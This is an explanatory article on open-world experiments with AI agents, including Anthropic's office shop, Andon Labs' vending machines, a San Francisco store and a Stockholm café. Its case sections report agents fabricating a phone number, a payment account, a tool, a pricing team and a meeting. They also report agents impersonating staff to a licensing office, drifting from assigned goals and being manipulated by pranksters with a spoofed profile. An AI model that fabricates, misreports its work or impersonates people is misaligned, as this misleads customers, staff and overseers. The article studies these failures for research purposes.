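# Open-world agent experiments as a way to find unanticipated failures

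## Agents, controlled evaluations and open-world experiments

In an open-world experiment, researchers run an AI agent for a long time among real people, money, services or platforms, and study it mainly by reading the record of what it did. Since 2025, agents in these experiments have kept shops, run a café, raised money for charity and published software. Researchers run them partly to learn what agents can achieve, and partly because the agents fail in ways nobody had planned to test. Researchers disagree about whether cheaper methods would find the same failures, and much of the dispute concerns how agents behave after hundreds or thousands of actions.

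### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions and sees their results. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The model receives instructions and a list of tools, such as a web search or a program for sending email, and writes a request to use one. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it.

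*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the software around an agent's model into a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes back into inputs, and a scaffold, which adds tools, memory and planning aids. In its broader sense, "scaffold" covers both, along with the prompts. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if one's scaffold gives it better notes or clearer tools.

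A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a run of several weeks produces far more than that. One way around the limit is compaction, in which the model summarises its history when the window is nearly full and a new window starts from the summary. Another is note-taking, in which the agent writes to files outside the window and reads them later. The agent that ran an office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* did this with its balances and cash-flow projections. An agent can also give part of its work to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty window and returns only a short summary.

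So by the third week, the events of the first are no longer in the model's context. The model works from a summary, perhaps a summary of summaries, and whichever notes it opens. A complete log can still exist outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores every event in such a log, so that the agent can go back to passages that a summary dropped. If the agent can't go back to the log, the researcher who reads it afterwards knows more about the run than the agent did at any point, and a decision that looks absurd in the log may have been reasonable given the agent's notes.

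### Why behaviour changes as the history grows

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same throughout a run. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that the agent still changes because its memory does. A summary may omit a detail that later matters, similar entries may crowd out the right one, or the agent may keep using a fact that is out of date. The agent may also lose information when the operators switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues generated artificial histories of 50 to 200 sessions and tested 10 memory systems on them in more than 400 runs. Accuracy fell overall, at rates that varied with the memory system. The decline could be hard to notice from outside because an agent could give a well-formed reply even after the value it needed had gone from its memory.

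Forgetting explains only some of the failures on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an almost trivial task, looking up a number for each word in a supplied dictionary and keeping a running total. Nearly all of the models got the first step right. Among open models answering without intermediate reasoning, even the best got through 15 turns without error less than half the time. Some of this is compounding: a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error. But accuracy on the individual steps fell too. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories to contain errors at chosen rates. The more errors a history contained, the more new ones the model made at turn 100. Accuracy still fell a little when the history had no errors, so length itself contributes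 something. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by their own past errors.

It is unclear how much length contributes to agents' failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 synthesis, cites a finding that web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed within a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the context window.

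Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, blames the number of dependent steps instead. Seven of nine models always solved a tool-use task with two steps, and none solved the sixteen-step version more than a third of the time. In companion tasks, trimming the history made the decline steeper. The tasks were synthetic and many of the models were small or old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The two findings are compatible, because a long history may distract a model and trimming it may remove information the model needs.

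Agents can lose track of goals as well as facts. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of goal drift (an agent's movement away from the objective in its instructions), found some drift in every agent it covered. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models in charge of a simulated hedge fund, told them to maximise profit, and sent them messages pressing for lower emissions. The models kept to the goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of this test. Each experiment had only ten runs, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the difference between starting fresh and inheriting a drifted history is large. An operator who upgrades the model halfway through a long run gives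 the new model this kind of inherited history.

Users can shift an agent's behavior without deliberately pressuring it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user kept remarking that similar actions needed no extra checks. The agent wrote this laxer habit into its memory file, where later sessions would pick it up, and no single message was responsible. Long exchanges can also move a model away from its usual assistant character, which is called persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that this drift tends to follow messages that disclose emotional vulnerability or press the model to reflect on its own processes, while bounded tasks and technical questions keep the character steady.

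Such failures are a minority of those people report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases as "accumulated behavioral drift", its term for failures that build up over a history of interaction, though that share must depend on how long the agents in the collection ran. Some of these failures also disappear with the next model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, so engineers at Anthropic added resets to the harness. When they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets were useless.

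### Two ways to study an agent

Most of these results come from controlled evaluations, which are repeatable tests in which researchers fix the setting, and usually the scoring, in advance. Such tests are good at separating causes. For example, Zhu and colleagues can regenerate an identical history, score the answers by rule, and replace the model in one run but not in a matching run.

An open-world experiment lacks most of that. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions for distinguishing open-world experiments from controlled evaluations.

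| Dimension | Closer to a controlled evaluation | Closer to an open-world experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, cut off from real people and services | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Work that would take a person minutes or hours | Work that would take a person days or weeks, in many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task, or few enough to inspect closely |
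| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may step in at obstacles incidental to the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score over many runs | In-depth reading of logs |

Their own trial is near the right-hand side on all five. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, for $25. It then spent ten days constantly checking for Apple's decision, which cost roughly another $975. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent could not find login details it already had.

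Kapoor and colleagues designed the dimensions to measure what agents can do, but human intervention can have a drawback when the aim is to find failures. Helping an agent past a broken login page shows more of its ability, but it may also hide what the agent would have done if it had stayed stuck, which is sometimes worth observing.

No single dimension determines whether a test counts as open-world, and the boundary is gradual. Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a model spent weeks on a children's video game, and a project in which Claude agents built a C compiler both ran inside sandboxes. Kapoor and colleagues still count them as open-world because each was one long task that people examined qualitatively. The office shop was less open than it sounds, since its email tool could not send real emails and Anthropic's partner Andon Labs played the wholesaler. Real-world use does not automatically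 count as an experiment. Anthropic used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, but mainly to fix them. Kapoor and colleagues would include such work only where someone has systematically documented the agent's part in public.

### Unanticipated by whom?

An unanticipated failure is one that was on no test plan before someone first saw it, but it is unclear whose plans count. The term could mean only that the experiment's designers had no measure for the failure. It could also mean that specialists in the field would not have named the failure if asked, or that nobody had written it down anywhere, whether in a paper, a bug report or a forum post. The last standard is far harder to meet and to check.

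In the App Store trial, Apple's form asked for a telephone number, and the agent made one up. The researchers were measuring whether the app got published and how often people had to help, and an agent that invents a number without telling anyone does well on both measures. They found the invention in the logs. It is unlikely to have surprised the field, because Anthropic had already reported that its shop agent told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It seems less familiar that the same agent asked for help with its login details but not with the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that they encouraged the invention by telling the agent it would be judged on avoidable requests for help.

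Controlled tests can surprise their designers too. Kapoor and colleagues note that many benchmark flaws become apparent only when a more capable model finds a shortcut the designers had not foreseen.

### What it takes to find a failure

Researchers can discover a failure only if the setting can produce it, it occurs in their runs, and someone notices it. The implications of this come from elementary probability, not from a published result.

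If the setting cannot produce the failure, the chance of finding it is zero however many runs there are. Suppose that it can, that the failure occurs with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of finding it = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × chance of noticing it if it occurs.

Take a failure that turns up in 1% of runs. Twenty runs will show it with a probability of about 18%, and 300 runs with about 95%. If there is only an even chance that anyone notices, those figures drop to about 9% and 48%. (This treats noticing as a single chance for the whole set of runs. If every occurrence gives the readers a fresh even chance, 300 runs come out at about 78%.)

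For some failures, many short runs are better than one long one, as these numbers suggest, but p depends on what a run consists of. A failure with a 1% chance of occurring on any given day has about a 26% chance of occurring in a 30-day run. A failure that needs weeks of accumulated history cannot occur in a ten-minute run that starts from nothing, so 300 such runs are no more likely to find it than one. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, most models looked sound from a fresh start, so a test that used only fresh starts would have missed the problem. The researchers still exposed it in a simulation, by inserting a bad history instead of waiting for one to build up.

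Of the conditions for finding an unanticipated failure, noticing it is the easiest to take for granted. Automatic scoring covers only what its designer chose to check. People reading logs can see more, but the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own logs may contain notable behaviour they have not found.

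### Three views of what the trials are worth

People who run open-world experiments tend to think these reveal failures that no test designer would have listed. Anthropic called its shop a "logical next step" after Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. People who build benchmarks are more inclined to think that controlled evaluations would reveal the same failures at lower cost and with clearer causes. Zhu and colleagues make a similar case for isolating failures "that are hard to disentangle in production traces". Engineers who operate agents for customers are likely to think that ordinary commercial use reveals the failures anyway. Mittal, a software engineer at Microsoft AI, describes systems that pass every offline check and then degrade in live work.

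Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and Kapoor and colleagues regard benchmarks and open-world evaluations as complements. Still, much of the disagreement is about which quantity in the formula is small. Someone who doubts that a simulated shop can produce the interesting failures will not care that it is cheap to run a thousand times, while someone who thinks it can will regard a real shop that trades for a month as a sample of one. Commercial use supplies more runs than any laboratory could pay for, but it leaves customers to notice most of the failures, and they see the agent's replies and not its logs.

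## What happened when AI agents ran real shops and a café

The experiments began with a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran it as a shop for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs then put newer models in charge and added more machines. In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a shop on a San Francisco street and a café in Stockholm.

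Most of the public record comes from these two companies, or from journalists who spoke to Andon Labs. These sources chose which episodes to tell, and strange ones make better stories. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop other than marketing Andon Labs. So the record is better evidence that particular failures happened than of how common they are.

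### The office shop

Anthropic used a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, to tell the model to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic also told the model that it was a digital agent and that it could pay people at Andon Labs by the hour to restock the machine.

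Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, wasn't told that the wholesalers it emailed were really Andon Labs. The goods, money and customers were real, though nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic. They tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers could much more easily persuade it to give up money.

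One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and metal cubes became popular. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Buying a large batch of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop was also selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free, and Claudius changed nothing when someone pointed this out.

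The invented account was supposedly on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not say who caught the mistake or whether any money went to the wrong place.

Claudius also failed to stick to its own decisions. An employee asked why the shop offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. It also attributes many of the mistakes to insufficient scaffolding and mentions problems with learning and memory. Any of these could explain why the discounts returned, and nobody ran a comparison to find out which did.

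### The night of 31 March

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent's replies turned hostile, and it threatened to find another restocking service. During the same overnight exchange, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. From then on, it wrote as if it were human.

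The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Once Claudius noticed that it was 1 April, it used the date to explain its behaviour. Its notes recorded a meeting in which Anthropic security supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave the puzzled employees this explanation and then went back to running the shop.

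Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It acknowledges misleading Claudius about parts of the set-up, for example by telling it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, but does not claim that this was the cause. The system prompt had plainly identified the model as a digital agent, so a missing instruction can't have been the whole problem. The agent got out of its false belief by recording a meeting that never happened, and a later Claudius that consulted only its notes would have found that false record. Anthropic describes the episode as a single example and does not predict that other agents will behave this way.

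### Newer models and a chief executive

By December 2025, when Anthropic reported on a second phase, the business had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claude Sonnet 4 had replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 came later. The business had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, track customers in a database, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to make each purchase.

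Anthropic thinks that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Later, its instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but its promises were more realistic. It is impossible to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the set-up continually, with no clean break between the phases, and customers had also begun to tire of haggling.

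Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, which probably didn't help. The manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

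Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour celebrated the business going from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Anthropic likened these messages to the "spiritual bliss" pattern it had described in Claude 4 models. More forceful prompting eventually curbed the exchanges.

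Other mistakes appeared only when an employee made a particular request or report. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the engineer would buy the onions elsewhere and the two sides would settle the difference between the contract price and the market price. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

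During the vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for the name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius apparently confused the name of the post with its holder and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the job to Seymour, as they had intended.

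### Other offices and a newsroom

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines it ran in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The machines used six models, served more than 500 users and made over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. The report's examples are anonymous and some may come from Anthropic's shop, so adding them to Anthropic's list could count some events twice.

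The company's staff could check almost every customer conversation on Slack, but there was too much text for them to read all the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other. They had other language models scan short, overlapping stretches of the record for obvious problems as it came in, and occasionally gave a reasoning model much longer stretches. A scan of only a few messages often can't establish whether an agent's statement is true.

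The most expensive example began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 invented a Happy Hour during which everything cost $1. The agent offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer bought a thousand of these, getting $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent calculated that Happy Hour orders that had brought in $40 would cost about $493,345 to fulfil. Much of this loss never occurred. After someone asked whether the offer made financial sense, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

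In another case, an agent running on GPT-5 invented a tool. When one of Andon Labs' founders asked how it was using Amazon, it described a script that filled a shopping cart and stopped before payment, and it gave the tool's name and inputs when he asked for them. When he accused it of lying and mentioned that he might shut it down, it offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool did not exist. An agent on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, made up a four-person pricing team. In its reasoning, it reminded itself not to fabricate real names, then immediately invented four. The same model also produced a safety inspection report with a false link and a finding of no fire hazards.

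Andon Labs reports that practically all the deception it found was of this kind, with an agent making something up to please the person it was talking to. In these three cases, that person was an Andon Labs founder pressing the agent for details. The cases are therefore fair evidence of how the models behave under such questioning, but weaker evidence of how they treat ordinary customers. The company accepts a similar trade-off in its trials generally. People at most sites tried to trick the agents several times a day, which exposed weaknesses quickly but made the setting less realistic.

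Andon Labs' agents also used grand language like that Anthropic saw between its agents, but in a darker form. When the Andon Labs team was slow to answer customers who wanted refunds, a chief executive agent filled its reasoning with text in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that such language seemed to build up over time as models interacted with themselves or one another. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently, but Andon Labs saw no agent act on the talk of empire.

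Two further attempts failed because a person had to approve the last step. Andon Labs' software identified Slack users to the agents only by name, so pranksters created a profile identical to an employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million got an agent to draft an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, but a human reviewer stopped it. It is hard to know how much worse the results would have been without these checks.

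Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in fooling Claudius, so the company gave the agent to outsiders, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes it as "quickly manipulated", and Anthropic says that the reporters found creative ways to get things for free. Anthropic does not report how the two set-ups compared in the newsroom. That comparison would have been useful because the second set-up had done better at Anthropic, but among employees who were already bored with trying to fool the agent.

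### A shop with employees

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna's job was to run a retail business and manage its human staff.

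Luna dealt directly with outsiders, which Claudius could not do in the first phase. It found decorators on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It also advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

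It is harder to establish how independently Luna runs the rest. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" about broken tools or uncertain strategy. Other agents in these trials have described a tool, a pricing team and a meeting that did not exist, so an agent's description of its own working arrangements is weak evidence.

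The shop soon had too many kinds of scented candle and too few staff for a busy weekend. Luna changed the staffing after a discussion with the team. It did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see her face because her camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. It offered some people work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), also lists false statements by Luna about what it had done in the store, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. A language model wrote the entry's summary, so these claims need confirmation from a better source.

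The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. The shop still had not made a profit when Luna dismissed an employee that August.

For months before the dismissal, Luna did almost nothing about an employee who kept arriving late, which left the shop closed for hours at a time. Luna had written a staff handbook in the spring that covered lateness, but the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory", as Barmann quotes Andon Labs. Luna decided to dismiss the employee only after people at the company reminded the agent that the handbook existed. By then the employee had been testing the limits in other ways. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.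 After deciding on the dismissal, Luna rather quickly recommended a replacement, a possibly underqualified candidate who had missed the first interview appointment.

An employee at the shop confirmed the firing to visiting reporters from Pirate Wires, but the reasons for it come only from the company. Barmann suspects that the people at Andon Labs led the agent to its decision, which came immediately after their reminder. The lost handbook does not fully explain the delay, since a manager hardly needs a written policy to object when the shop is shut. Luna's earlier leniency looks much like Claudius's generosity with discounts, but no one has tested whether they have the same cause.

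### The café

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in mid-April 2026 and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000 and a short brief to run the café at a profit, be friendly and work out the operational details. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating.

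Ordering went much worse. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and when the baristas explained this, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes Andon Labs' account of these problems on his blog, also describes a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed the odder purchases to customers.

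Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, telling reporters that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. This would explain repeat purchases, perhaps including the ten separate orders that PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports Mona placed with one supplier in 48 hours, incurring $106 in delivery fees. It doesn't explain the eggs, because an agent that remembered every order could still have failed to consider whether the kitchen could cook eggs.

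Mona also caused problems for people outside the company. Its first application for the seating permit included its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". It also posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, according to PYMNTS. Willison considers it unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others. The staff had at least applied for their jobs, but Mona's mistakes affected them too. In a report by the news agency AFP, carried by Newsbeast as *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a barista said that Mona sent messages late at night and did not always handle leave correctly. A barista also came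 in on his day off for a 5 a.m. delivery.

By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. That spending included setup costs, so later sales are a better measure of how well Mona ran the café. In its first week it served 50 to 80 customers a day, according to AFP. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Curiosity and press coverage may have inflated the early numbers, so the fall does not by itself show that Mona's management got worse.

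### The failures compared

The table lists the main failures and, where reported, who noticed them. "Recurred" means that similar behaviour happened again in the same trial or a related one, whether or not it had the same cause.

| What happened | When in the run | Who noticed | Whether it recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius sent customers to an invented payment account | Phase one, date unreported | Unreported | Lasted for a time; no later case reported |
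| Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Phase one, after a joke request | Unreported; the loss showed in the accounts | Some cube types made a profit in phase two |
| Claudius dropped discount codes, then restored them | Phase one, within days of the decision | A customer questioned the original discount | Discounts fell in phase two, while refunds and credits rose |
| Claudius claimed to be human | 31 March to 1 April 2025 | Andon Labs and Anthropic employees | No repeat reported |
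| Claudius and Seymour Cash talked all night about transcendence | Phase two, overnight | Project staff the next morning | Yes, until staff changed the prompts |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash agreed to an illegal onion contract | Phase two | Another employee | No repeat reported |
| Claudius declared an employee chief executive | Phase two, during the vote on a name | The project's overseers | An agent in Andon Labs' trials made a customer chairman of its board |
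| An agent sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | By August 2025, during its Happy Hour | Someone who asked about the finances | The same agent priced a Cybertruck at $1 |
| A GPT-5 agent invented an Amazon tool | By August 2025 | An Andon Labs founder | It repeated the claim under questioning; another model invented a pricing team |
| Luna lost track of its staff handbook | Within about four months of opening | Andon Labs staff | No repeat reported |
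| Mona ordered unusable or excessive stock | From the first week | Baristas | Yes, repeatedly |

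## The view that open-ended trials find failures nobody would have listed

When Andon Labs set up the office shop, its founders expected Claudius to work like a data analyst, noticing which snacks sold, buying more of them and trying new ones. They had not designed it to take orders, but customers placed them anyway. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, co-founder Axel Backlund recalls that customers asked for "all kinds of weird things that we did not anticipate". The metal cubes and the onion contract both began with such requests. A test built on the founders' expectations would have measured how well the agent chose snacks.

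### Why supporters want real settings

Anthropic says that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far", and that the shop exposed the company to "the sheer variety of unexpected situations" that can arise when a model has autonomy.

Andon Labs has a longer-term reason for running such trials. Its founders expect companies to stop checking agents' work once agents become far faster than the people checking them, and they would rather find out what goes wrong while the stakes are small. Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from human oversight "a mirage". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview from August 2025, co-founder Lukas Petersson compares the company's businesses to a staging environment, where engineers try out software before customers get it. A few closely monitored shops fall between a complete sandbox, which he argues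 would give too little information about a potentially dangerous model, and a release to everyone at once, which he argues might be too dangerous.

The founders also worry that models can tell when they are in a simulation. In one version of Vending-Bench, the model behaved worse after they told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. They do not know whether a model would act the same way if it mistook real customers for simulated ones, and they give this uncertainty as a reason for real-world tests.

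Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are limited because a designer has to specify a task precisely to score it automatically, and much of what happens in real work is hard to specify. Their App Store trial succeeded by its main measure, because Apple published the app. But the app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshots had visible formatting errors. The agent also unexpectedly cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked to save money. According to the logs, it did this while waiting for Apple, by handing its status checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter memory files.

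Kapoor and colleagues add that realistic sandboxes are becoming so laborious to build that using the real environment can be more efficient. The office shop gives this some support. Andon Labs built the first version in about three days by replacing the simulated parts of Vending-Bench's code, not counting the months of supervision that followed.

These supporters have a stake in this view. Andon Labs makes money by showing AI companies how their models behave in such settings, and Petersson says it chooses projects by asking what would be fun. This may affect which settings get tried, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

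### The argument and its critics

The argument can be put in three steps:

1. A scored test reveals only the failures that its designer thought to score.
2. Agents can fail in too many ways for anyone to list them all beforehand.
3. So researchers need some method of looking that does not depend on a list.

Almost by definition, a score measures only what the designer chose to score. But researchers can read the logs of a controlled test too. Kapoor and colleagues describe the invented phone number as "invisible to outcome-only metrics", yet someone reading the logs could have found the same invention in a sandbox with a copy of Apple's form. Petersson similarly complains that a run of his own simulation, Vending-Bench, produces an enormous record and that keeping only the final number is "very wasteful". Someone who prefers controlled evaluations can therefore accept the whole argument and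 conclude that researchers should read more logs from simulations.

The claim that nobody could list all the failures is more open to dispute. During the vote on a name for the chief executive, one participant said Apple's Tim Cook had told him that all 164,000 Apple employees supported his suggestion, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. A test plan probably wouldn't have included that exact event, but it could easily have included "accepts customers' claims without evidence", which covers this episode and several others. Critics who consider the failures familiar weaknesses say that a list needs only the kinds of failure, and that there may not be many.

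Supporters can reply that a tester with a broad heading still has to think of a specific claim to try, and that how the claim is presented matters. According to the founders, Claudius usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages but believed every story that someone built up over ten or more. A designer who had the right heading but tested it with a single lie might have passed the agent.

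Andon Labs makes a similar point about the pranksters who used a duplicate Slack profile to talk an agent into selling a MacBook cheaply, though the sale never went through. It admits that better foresight could easily have prevented the incident, but says it is difficult to identify every security flaw before deployment. These claims are compatible, since foreseeing every flaw is much harder than foreseeing any one of them, which may be easy.

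Even if the argument succeeds, to justify running agents in real shops, supporters must also show that real people and platforms bring out failures that simulated ones do not, and that somebody should set up trials to look for them. People who build benchmarks doubt that the customers need to be real, while engineers who run agents commercially doubt that special trials are needed, because their customers already use agents in ways nobody listed.

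Andon Labs' founders partly disagree about how realistic their trials are. Petersson thinks a vending machine at an AI company is probably less realistic than the simulation, because the staff treat it as a mascot and try to trick it. Backlund suspects people will mess with any agent they can chat with. Petersson accepts this, but thinks customers who didn't know an AI was running the machine would behave more like the simulated ones.

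Even open-ended trials rely partly on lists. Andon Labs looks for broad categories such as deception and power-seeking, and tells its monitoring models to report clear misalignment or obviously harmful content. A failure that fits none of these descriptions could pass unnoticed. To widen the search, the company asks its agents every day to reflect on their goals. It also has them keep private notes, which it reads after telling them that nobody else can see what they write. Backlund still thinks his team is probably missing some things.

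### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Statisticians have argued for decades about how to look for things nobody predicted. They distinguish exploratory research, in which people examine observations to find hypotheses worth testing, from confirmatory research, in which people test a hypothesis they fixed before seeing the data. Gelman's *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022) quotes a version of this distinction by Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin, who contrast planned tests of hypotheses formed beforehand with unplanned tests of hypotheses formed afterwards.

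The statistician John Tukey championed exploratory research. In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* (1980), he described a willingness to look for what can be seen, "whether or not anticipated", as central to it. He was writing about graphs, but reading an agent's log serves much the same purpose. He also thought that neither exploratory nor confirmatory research was enough alone, and that it would be madness to replace either with the other. *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018), which quotes him on this, warns that exploratory work will stay hidden unless institutions reward it. With AI agents, exploratory work may already be partly better rewarded than confirmatory work, since a strange story from an agent-run shop can reach the newspapers and a careful attempt to repeat it probably won't.

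In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr named a common way of confusing the two. He called it HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if the researcher had held it all along. A hypothesis made to fit some data is bound to fit them, so the same data cannot also test it. Readers who believe that the researcher predicted the result will give it too much weight.

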